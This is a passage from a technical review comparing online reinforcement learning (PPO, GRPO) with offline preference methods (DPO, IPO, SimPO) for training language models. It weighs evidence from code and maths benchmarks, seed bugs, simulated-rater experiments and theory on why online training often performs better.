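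PPO still trained on programs the current policy had just generated, while iterative DPO trained on batches generated before each round. When all five programs for a problem failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. DPO can lower its loss on such a pair by learning the difference in style between the dataset's code and the model's own. The two methods also differed in loss, amount of training and tuning effort. The tests therefore rule out one explanation, but not fresh samples, the loss, regularisation or compute.

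PPO's advantage over the SFT model also depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, PPO scored slightly below the SFT model at all three levels of difficulty, while at 34 billion it was ahead by 5 to 8 points. This may be because a larger model writes correct programs more often, so more of its attempts earn a reward that PPO can learn from, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

The DPO scores on code are so low that they look like failed training. After one pass, the policy solved nothing and wrote meaningless snippets, so it had lost abilities it had before. Other teams did not see this collapse. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO on pairs labelled by unit tests produced working policies whether the programs came from the policy or from another model. Training on the policy's own programs gave scores only 0.5 to 3.7 points higher.

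In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) used a policy-gradient loss to train models only on existing code written by people. The data were 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems, each with its recorded result. The share of simple Python problems solved at the first attempt rose by 48% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 31% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. Code Llama, the family that Xu and colleagues used, benefited least. Anand and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data matched the submissions poorly.

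Anand and colleagues' training runs were also unstable. The small Qwen model peaked after four passes and solved no problems by the seventh, and the other models collapsed similarly when the learning rate was high enough. DPO's score of zero on CodeContests may therefore be due to the model family, the learning rate or the preference pairs. Anand and colleagues' results show that a fixed set of programs can improve a policy, but not that DPO would have worked on the same data, because they used a different loss.

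### Eight algorithms in one codebase

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) built a single framework to run every algorithm, which removes differences between codebases. The algorithms shared model loading, optimiser and evaluation code. Li used the framework for about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The task was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts.

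The main comparison covers eight algorithms, seven of which appear below. SimPO is a DPO variant that drops the reference model and uses each response's average log-probability per token. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are online algorithms, all versions of GRPO.

| GSM8K score (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
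| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | | |
| GSPO (online) | 19.9 | 39.6 | | |
| CISPO (online) | 0.2 | 5.2 | | |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points. This gap is much larger than the variation between runs, since the three SGRPO runs scored between 57.5 and 58.6 and the three DPO runs between 48.2 and 49.6. Li attributes the gap to the advantage of online over offline training. But the other two online algorithms scored well below DPO, so the choice of online algorithm mattered more than whether training was online or offline. SGRPO also used about eight times as much GPU time as DPO, and plain SFT on worked solutions came within 3.6 points of SGRPO.

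GSPO and CISPO probably failed more because of their settings than because of the algorithms themselves. Pan found GSPO in all seven of the training frameworks he examined and CISPO in six, and such wide adoption would be unlikely if they normally ruined a model. In Li's CISPO runs, the clip cut off 73 to 85% of the updates, and the measured KL divergence was not a valid number. Shared code removes differences only in the parts the algorithms share, so each loss function can still have its own bug or a poor default.

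The study also has no PPO run, although Li's framework includes PPO. It has no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters either, because each would have needed two GPUs. SGRPO trailed DPO by 1.5 points at the smallest size and led by 8.9 at the next, but these runs don't show how the two compare at larger sizes.

GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, so the training needed neither human preferences nor a learned reward model. This makes the scores easy to trust, but the experiment doesn't test how an online algorithm handles a reward model's mistakes, which is a large part of what separates PPO from DPO in ordinary RLHF.

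### Answer format and model size

SimPO's move from last place among the offline methods at the smaller sizes to first at 7 billion is the most striking result in the table. Much of it comes from how the benchmark reads answers. The strict score in the table counts an answer only if it has the expected format. A flexible score searches the text for the answer in a looser way. Li reports both for the original runs:

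| Strict / flexible score | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 10.7 / 62.9 | |
| SFT | 54.7 / 55.6 | 18.0 / 44.3 | 76.4 / 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 / 49.8 | 16.5 / 42.9 | 83.9 / 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 / 43.1 | 6.9 / 40.6 | 85.8 / 81.0 |

On the flexible score, DPO is the best method at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth of five. Size still changes the ranking, since SFT falls from first to last as the model grows, but SimPO no longer rises to the top. SFT and DPO raised the 3-billion model's strict score by a few points but lowered its flexible score by about 20.

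Format also inflates Li's estimate of how much more model size matters than the choice of algorithm. The strict scores rise by 58 to 79 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters, largely because the smaller model rarely used the expected format. The test prompts and training method also changed with size. The prompts contained no worked examples at 0.5 billion parameters and eight at 1.5 and 7 billion. The 7-billion runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, while the smaller models in the main comparison had all their weights trained. When Li repeated the 3-billion runs with LoRA, no score changed by more than 1.6 points. LoRA therefore probably did not cause the new ranking, although only full training at 7 billion could confirm this.

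The differences between algorithms nearly vanished on a harder test. Li gave the 1.5-billion-parameter policies 5,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and five methods that had spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K scored between 26.5 and 27.0. With that many questions, the sampling error of a single score is about 0.6 points, so the order of the five is not meaningful. All five had trained on GSM8K, and their advantages there did not carry over to MATH. How they would rank after training on MATH itself is unknown.

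### Random seeds

Two runs of the same algorithm differ because a random seed sets the order of the data, among other things, so researchers repeat runs with several seeds to learn how large a gap chance alone can produce. Li used three seeds, but the first result was suspicious because DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18 with all of them.

The cause was a default in PyTorch, the library the framework is built on. PyTorch's tool for distributing data between GPUs shuffles with seed 0 unless it is given another seed, and the framework never gave it one. Every run therefore saw the same examples in the same order and produced the same weights, so three runs amounted to one. After the repair, three DPO runs averaged 49.1, and SimPO's average fell from 43.4 to 38.7. The ranking of the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters did not change. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter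 runs, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size rests on one run of each. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs made after the repair differed by 4 points.

Many of the gaps between PPO and DPO in single-run studies are too small to interpret alone, given how much scores vary between training runs and between evaluations. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated runs of one recipe in which only the seed changed. The scores varied about twice as much as suggested by the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises against reporting a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning based on one seed. Sampling a model's answers during testing adds further noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on small maths benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5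 to 15 points.

### Twenty variants of DPO

If DPO performs worse than PPO because of its loss function, a better offline loss should close some of the gap. Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives. Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 of its variants, with five runs for each method, and compared every variant with the original.

If none of the 19 variants truly differed from DPO and the tests were independent, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

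The same problem affects the whole field. Pan counted 1,598 papers that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models between January 2025 and June 2026. If all these methods were useless and each had a single fair test at the 5% level, about 40 papers would still report a significant improvement.

A strict threshold also hides real differences. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9 against DPO's 49.8, with a p-value of 0.013. That four-point gain is larger than PPO's gain over DPO in any overall score that Ivison and colleagues reported. Li states that five runs were enough to detect a one-point difference, but a variant that varied as much between runs as DPO did would have needed a lead of about six points. The seed bug weakens the tests further. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with the same training loss, so those runs were probably not independent,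 though it is unclear why their accuracies differed.

Li also gave each variant its default settings, which for SimPO included $\beta = 0.1, the value used for DPO. SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the response, so at the same $\beta$, the signal inside the loss is 200 times weaker for 200-token responses. Poor settings could explain much of SimPO's collapse.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO and seven other offline losses, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. They trained every method on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT model. After tuning, SimPO with Llama 3.1 8B won 21.5% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, against 19.0% for DPO and 13.5% for the weakest method, with error margins of nearly 2 points. Tuning $\beta$ alone raised one method's win rate on a summarisation task by 43 points.

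The one real difference that remained was that losses that compare the two responses in a pair, as DPO's does, beat losses that push each response up or down separately. All four of the first kind outscored all four of the second on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but the two groups were about equal on a 3-billion-parameter model. Both studies thus suggest that replacing DPO's loss with another offline loss adds a few points at most. Neither tested whether PPO's loss would do better on the same responses.

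### Seventeen algorithms at one size

PPO did poorly in the largest comparison by number of runs, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 17 algorithms on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in more than 3,500 training runs. Every algorithm had the same tuning budget, three settings with three values each. A 7-billion-parameter model then compared each policy's responses with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts.

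| Win rate against the SFT model (%) | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online version) | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

The DPO in this table collected new preferences during training, so both it and PPO learned from fresh responses, and the comparison does not test ordinary offline DPO. PPO lost to DPO's simpler loss under these conditions, which is evidence against the idea that PPO wins because its update is better. The HH-RLHF result contradicts that of Xu and colleagues, whose PPO policy beat iterative DPO, though they used a larger model and sampled less often for DPO.

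The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of runs. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of more than 3 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. A gap of 10 or 11 points between PPO and DPO is a little over twice its standard error, and Spangher and colleagues did not correct for comparing 17 algorithms. GRPO's lead over PPO is uncertain for the same reasons, and a fair test of those two would also need matching batch sizes.

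Spangher and colleagues suspect that PPO's clip and KL penalty together keep the policy too close to where it started. That explanation can't be general, because the clip had no effect in Ivison and colleagues' default setup. Tuning is another possible explanation. The search for PPO covered the learning rate, the KL penalty's weight and sampling randomness. On two of the three tasks, the best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so a still lower one might have worked better. The search did not include batch size or advantage normalisation, the two settings that took Xu and colleagues' PPO from well below its SFT model to above it.

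## Experiments with a simulated rater

PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and the source of its responses, and most comparisons change both at once. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss the same and changed where the responses came from. They also replaced human raters with a large preference model, so they could measure a policy's quality as often as they liked.

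### A gold model in place of people

The simulated rater comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studies what happens when a policy exploits the errors of its reward model. The reward model's scores keep rising during training, but at some point people would start to like the answers less. Finding that point with human raters would take a huge number of judgements.

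Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", as the true rater. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. These proxies imperfectly copy the gold model, much as an ordinary reward model imperfectly copies human judgement. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

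They plotted the gold score against KL divergence from the starting policy, treating KL divergence as a budget that optimisation spends. For best-of-N, a formula gives the cost, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Picking the best of 16 responses costs about 1.8, and picking the best of 1,000 about 5.9. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

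The fitted constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. A larger $a$ means a steeper initial rise, and a larger $b$ means the proxy's errors outweigh the gains sooner. For best-of-N, true quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and then falls, even while the proxy's scores climb. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could be optimised further before true quality fell.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL divergence. In this setup, the penalty did no more than early stopping would have, which is evidence that an explicit penalty is not the source of PPO's lead. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

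Gao and colleagues also found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. Policy changes unrelated to the reward, such as favouring one synonym over another, can increase KL divergence without affecting quality. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms have optimised.

The method remains in use with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their simplified mathematical model, a policy that has moved by a KL divergence of $K$ and learned from $M$ comparisons can gain at most

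$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards across responses and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The bound holds with or without a separate reward model, so offline and online training face the same ceiling. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further movement cannot raise the ceiling, so the right KL budget depends on the amount of preference data.

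More data raises that ceiling very slowly. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The measured peaks closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest proxy a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of stored samples, not policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### One loss for online and offline training

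Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on the original labels as their gold model and used it to relabel every pair. They then fitted a proxy preference model with 770 million parameters to the new labels. The policy, also with 770 million parameters, started from an SFT model trained on both responses of every pair in all four datasets, so it could already write similar responses.

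Both online and offline training used IPO (identity preference optimisation), a relative of DPO. With $\ell_\theta$ as the log-ratio from the DPO loss, the IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\ell_\theta(x,y_c) - \ell_\theta(x,y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the two log-ratios grows, whereas IPO sets a target for the margin and penalises overshooting it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in these experiments, the target is 5. Training then aims to multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^5$, about 148. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 1.6. (Tang and colleagues print the target as $\beta/2$, but their appendix and the derivation in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) both give $1/(2\beta)$.)

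They chose IPO over PPO because PPO's update assumes responses from the current policy, which leaves no obvious offline version to compare it with. IPO accepts pairs from any source and needs no value model. Online IPO is still closer to PPO than the squared loss suggests. When both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of the loss works out to

$$-\frac{4}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p(y\succ\pi_\theta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

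where $p(y\succ\pi_\theta)$ is the chance that the labeller prefers $y$ to another response from the same policy. The bracket is a policy gradient with a KL penalty, and a win rate takes the place of the reward. So online IPO pursues much the same goal as PPO without the clip or the value model.

The main comparisons involve three kinds of training run:

| | Responses | Labels | Order of the pairs |
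|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Written by the current policy | Proxy | As generated |
| Offline | From the original dataset | Gold model | Fixed dataset |
| Shuffled | The online run's responses | The same proxy labels | Random |

Offline training had more accurate labels, because they came directly from the gold model, while online training relied on a proxy fitted to those labels. Offline training also had more tuning. Tang and colleagues ran online training with one set of hyperparameters, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task. For offline training, they varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of steps (4,000 or 20,000), then plotted the checkpoints from all these runs together.

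Each policy's score was its win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as the judge. The opponent had been trained online with the gold model as its labeller, an advantage none of the tested policies had.

On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Online training generally did better at a given KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The difference between the peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Gao and colleagues' warning about KL divergence casts some doubt on the comparison at equal KL divergence, since offline training may drift more in ways that don't affect quality. The warning doesn't affect the comparison of peaks, which doesn't depend on the KL divergence at which each run peaked.

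### The same responses in a different order

Online training might perform better because its changing policy produces a wider range of responses than the dataset contains. To test this coverage hypothesis, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run along with its proxy label. They then trained on those pairs offline, starting again from the same SFT model.

Training on the pairs in their original order must reproduce the online run, because the same model takes the same steps on the same data. Tang and colleagues confirmed that it did, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. But losing just one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply.

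Training on the pairs in shuffled order did little better overall than ordinary offline training and much worse than online training. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled run came close to the online one. In further runs, a little shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped only when the order was much more random. Samples therefore seem to work if they come from a recent version of the policy, even if it isn't the current one.

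The shuffled and online runs share their prompts, responses, labels, loss and starting model. A gap between them therefore cannot come from coverage, label accuracy or the labeller's knowledge, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. Comparing the shuffled run with ordinary offline training is less clean, because the shuffled run uses the online run's responses but not the gold labels. Wider coverage might have helped while the weaker labels hurt, leaving little net change.

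Shuffling changes more than how recent the samples are. One consequence concerns regularisation. Expanding the IPO loss produces a term with the squared margin, $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. When both responses come from the current policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\Big] = 2\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

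so the squared term acts as a KL penalty. With responses from anywhere else, the equality generally fails. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, argue that this failure is an important source of the gap between online and offline training. A shuffled run would then lose part of its regularisation at the same time as its fresh samples.

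Nguyen and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no new responses. They weighted each offline pair by how much more likely the current policy was than the reference model to write the pair's two responses, and capped the weights. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model and a weak KL penalty, most of the other offline methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version of DPO kept its quality at a much lower KL divergence.

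This supports regularisation as part of the explanation, but the weights also shrank during training, so the policy learned from fewer and fewer pairs. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. Better regularisation seems unlikely to close the whole gap, since *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close it.

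The original order may also work as a curriculum, since the early pairs come from a policy close to the SFT model and the later ones from a policy that has already improved. The proxy's labels also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training text, so shuffling moves some of the least accurate labels to the start of training.

A different control could separate some of these effects. Tang and colleagues took their idea from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which showed that a passive learner generally fails to learn adequately from the data stream that was enough for an active learner with the same architecture. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) distinguishes two such learners. A "passive" agent samples at random from the active agent's finished data, while a "tandem" agent receives the same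 batches as the active agent in the same order and differs from it only in its initial weights.

The shuffled policy resembles the passive agent. A tandem policy would start from a slightly different SFT model and train on the online run's pairs in order. It would keep the curriculum and the timing of the label errors, but another policy would have written the responses. If it matched the online run, the order of the pairs would matter more than whether the policy wrote the responses itself. Tang and colleagues did not report such a test.

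### Training on better responses

Offline training might also perform worse because weak models generated the responses. Tang and colleagues used the final policy from the online run to generate both responses to each prompt, labelled the pairs with the gold model and trained a policy on them offline for 20,000 steps. This policy was only slightly better than the SFT model, although its training data came from a policy with a much higher win rate.

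Tang and colleagues see a conflict with theory here. If the pairs come from a policy $\mu$ that gives every response some probability, the best policy under the IPO loss is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(p(y\succ\mu)/\beta\big)$$

where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses an explicit solution of this kind to separate the influence of the sampling distribution from that of the reference model. Tang and colleagues interpret the formula as predicting an improvement on $\mu$, and suspect that it failed because real data leave most responses out.

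The formula gives a weaker guarantee than that, because its KL penalty is measured from the reference model, not from $\mu$. A policy that copied $\mu$ would win half its comparisons against $\mu$ but incur a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\mu$ from the reference model. The optimum is therefore guaranteed a win rate against $\mu$ of only $0.5 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a KL divergence of 5, the guaranteed win rate is zero. If the online policy had moved that far from the reference model, the poor result wouldn't contradict the theory, even with perfect coverage.

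The experiment shows that better-written pairs alone are not enough, but it does not isolate the effect of quality. The new responses were also further from what the SFT model would write, and the two responses in each pair were closer in quality. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses helped DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but in their pairs the rejected responses could stay poor.

### Judging responses and writing them

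A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also classify which of two responses is better, using its implicit reward. Offline policies may generate worse responses because they classify pairs poorly, so improving their classification accuracy might also improve their responses.

Tang and colleagues found almost the reverse. Offline policies agreed with the gold model on 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs, and online policies on about 50% or less, which is no better than guessing. The online policies still wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, agreement with the gold model had little correlation with win rate.

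Offline training also reduced the probability of the chosen responses more than online training did. This preference displacement, which Lambert describes, can improve classification without making the policy more likely to write the chosen responses. Online training uses responses that the policy already tends to write, so each update directly affects its output.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Using its implicit reward, the model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but never generated a correct one itself.

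Accuracy and quality are sometimes related, though. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO training, measuring how often it gave the chosen response the higher probability. This accuracy and the win rate rose together while the model was close to its starting point, but later the accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Mixing early and late checkpoints could therefore hide a real relationship, which may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found no correlation among their offline policies.

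The labeller's accuracy remains a possible explanation. The online policy learned from the proxy's judgements, and the proxy judged the online run's responses more accurately than either the online or the offline policy did. Part of the proxy's greater accuracy may come from its design, because it takes both responses as input and compares them directly, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each response separately, as DPO's implicit reward does. Tang and colleagues say a more careful test would use an ordinary reward model.

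Razin and colleagues later compared separate and implicit reward models that both score one response at a time. They trained both kinds from the same starting models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. The separate reward models were usually more accurate on new pairs from the same dataset and on paraphrased or translated responses. On maths and code, the implicit ones did as well or better. They attribute the difference to the fact that the implicit reward depends on exact words, so raising the score of one answer need not raise the score of another with the same meaning. A separate reward model can therefore be more accurate even without seeing both responses together.

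### When the labeller is unreliable

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that Tang and colleagues overlooked the quality of the reward model. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, Pythia policies and a larger gold model built on Mistral 7B. Their preference model scored one response at a time and started from the same SFT model as the policy.

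Zhang and colleagues compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO, in which the preference model picked the best and worst of several new responses to each prompt. They also tested an offline method that keeps the original responses but adds soft labels, which might give response A a 70% chance of being better than B instead of simply marking A as better. The table shows win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's responses and with the dataset's chosen responses. The last two columns show results after a share of the training labels was flipped.

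| Average win rate (%) | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Offline, with soft labels | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

When no labels were flipped, soft labels closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, even though the policy trained on no new responses. Two methods that softened every label by a fixed rule scored below plain DPO, so softening alone does not explain the gain. The gain also shrank when the soft labels came from an implicit reward model. Much of the apparent advantage of fresh samples may therefore come from having a separate preference model.

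The effect of sampling depended on label quality. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO fell far below offline DPO and won only 17% of comparisons with the SFT model it started from. The preference model had learned little from the noisy labels, and each round trained the policy further on that model's mistakes. A test with a reliable labeller, such as the one by Tang and colleagues, can't show how online training performs when the labels are poor.

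The other half of the gap, which remains without flipped labels, could come from the fresh responses, from choosing the best and worst of several, or from repeated rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not separate these three factors.

### A loss without rejected responses

The contrastive form of IPO could itself be the problem, since it allows the probability of both responses to fall. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a best-of-2 loss, which ignores the rejected response and fine-tunes on the chosen one:

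$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bo2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]$$

Online training still beat offline training on two of the three datasets in this comparison, so the contrastive loss cannot explain the whole gap. On the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training did about as well and was slightly ahead at higher KL divergence.

The shuffled run changed more, and with the best-of-2 loss it roughly matched online training over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached. In that case, coverage could account for most of the gap, and the order of the pairs hardly mattered.

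The importance of order depends on the loss. A likely reason is that a good answer is worth imitating whenever it appears in training, while a contrastive update on two answers that the policy would never write may only lower the probability of both. If that is right, fresh samples partly compensate for a weakness of contrastive losses, and a method that imitates good answers would need them less.

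### Larger policies

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the 770-million-parameter proxy, to test whether offline training could catch up with a large enough policy. They summarised each method by taking the win rate at the 90th percentile of all its runs and dividing it by the result for online training at the same size.

On two of three datasets, the shuffled runs moved much closer to online training as the policies grew. Ordinary offline training also moved closer, but more slowly. The results for Chatbot Arena were less clear. As policies grow, coverage therefore seems to explain more of the gap between offline and online training, and the order of the samples seems to explain less.

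The larger policies were also trained less. The batch size fell from 32 pairs to 16 and then 8, and the number of steps also fell. The SFT stage made three or four passes over its data for the smallest policy but only about half a pass for the largest. With fewer updates, an online policy stays closer to its starting point, so its early and late samples differ less and shuffling them should do less harm. The trend could therefore come from the shorter training as well as from the size.

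Another difficulty is that the 11-billion-parameter policy learned from a fixed proxy labeller with a fourteenth as many parameters. This may have limited the online run more than the offline run, which used gold labels. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to widen the gap again, but did not test this.

### Pairs close to the starting model

Tang and colleagues then looked for a property of the data that would help offline training. They built pairs from the SFT model, the online policy after 800 steps and the online policy after 4,000 steps, and labelled them with the gold model.

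| Source of the two responses | Close to the SFT model | Difference within the pair | Offline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Smaller | Good |
| SFT model and 800-step policy | One | Large | Good |
| 800-step and 4,000-step policies | Neither | Large | Poor |
| 4,000-step policy, twice | Neither | Small | Poor |

The original pairs count as close to the SFT model because the SFT model had trained on both responses in each pair. The two good datasets did about equally well, and which did better depended on the task. A large difference between the responses did not help when both were far from the SFT model. The most important factor was having at least one response like those the SFT model would write. Tang and colleagues explain that such data are nearly on-policy when training starts, so offline training can take the same first step as online training.

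This finding fits the coverage theory of Song and colleagues better than it may seem to, because Tang and colleagues used "coverage" in their hypothesis to mean the variety of responses. In the theory, coverage means that the data include the responses a policy near the reference model might write. Pairs from the 4,000-step policy mostly leave those out, so the loss does little to control the policy near its starting point.

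Closeness to the SFT model may matter less for stronger models. Geng and colleagues ran DPO on pairs written by two small Qwen models unrelated to the SFT model, and it worked as well as DPO on carefully selected responses. Large models trained on similar web text may write answers similar enough for the pairs to remain useful, or the benchmarks may measure different qualities from the gold model.

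### How far elimination goes

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is the key to online training's advantage. Much of their argument is by elimination, and they acknowledge that their five hypotheses do not cover every possibility. A hypothesis they reject as a full explanation may still explain part of the gap, as coverage appears to do for Chatbot Arena, the best-of-2 loss and larger policies.

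The shuffling test provides more direct evidence. It shows that the same pairs can produce a better policy when they are presented in the order that policy would have generated them. But the benefit could come from fresher samples, the stronger KL penalty that comes with them, the curriculum or the timing of the label errors. The test also leaves a question about the labeller unanswered, since a proxy fitted to the original pairs cannot contain more information about the rater than those pairs do.

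Most of the policies had 770 million parameters, and training used responses of at most 128 tokens. Current models are far larger and write much longer answers, so the result may not fully apply to them. The trend with policy size suggests that coverage might explain more of the gap for current models, but this is uncertain because the larger policies were trained less. The evaluation prompts also came from the training data, so the study doesn't show whether online training helps as much on new prompts.

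The simulated rater may also favour online training. The gold model and the proxy were both T5 models, so they may have made the same mistakes, including some a human rater would not make. Gao and colleagues raise the same concern about correlated reward models. A proxy that shares the gold model's mistakes looks more accurate than it would with human raters, and exploiting it lowers the policy's gold score less. Human labels are also less consistent than a fixed model's, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that iterative training can lose its advantage when labels are noisy enough.

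Finally, policies with the same KL divergence may have used different amounts of compute. In 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each, the online policy generated 256,000 responses, which the proxy then compared. Offline runs could take five times as many steps, but they reused stored text. Tang and colleagues deliberately left compute out of the comparison, so their curves do not show which method gives the better policy for the same compute.

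## Online and offline training with the same loss and the same labels

Tang and colleagues concluded that online training does better because of on-policy sampling. But the labels in their online runs came from a model fitted to the offline data, so it is unclear how those labels could teach the policy anything the original pairs could not. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues address this question in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (ICLR 2026). They prove that online and offline training should produce the same policy under idealised conditions, then report an experiment in which the two methods produce different policies.

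### Why sampling should add nothing

The argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then $C$ cannot carry more information about $A$ than $B$ does. In RLHF, people's preferences reach the new labels only through the preference data:

$$\text{preferences} \;\to\; \text{preference data} \;\to\; \text{reward model} \;\to\; \text{labels on new responses}$$

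The reward model's labels contain no information about the raters beyond what was in the original pairs, no matter how many responses the policy generates. The reward model also uses what its starting checkpoint learned in pretraining, but a DPO run can start from the same checkpoint.

The inequality limits how much information is available, but not how much of it a finite training run uses. Swamy and colleagues therefore also compare what RLHF and DPO would do with the same data if training were perfect. They assume that for every reward function the reward model can learn, there is a policy whose token log-probabilities add up to it, and that every policy's log-probabilities add up to a reward function the reward model can learn. They also assume that both procedures find the exact optimum. If the objective includes a reference model, the network must also be able to represent the policy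 that minimises the DPO loss among all possible policies. Under these assumptions, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies, whatever the size or coverage of the dataset.

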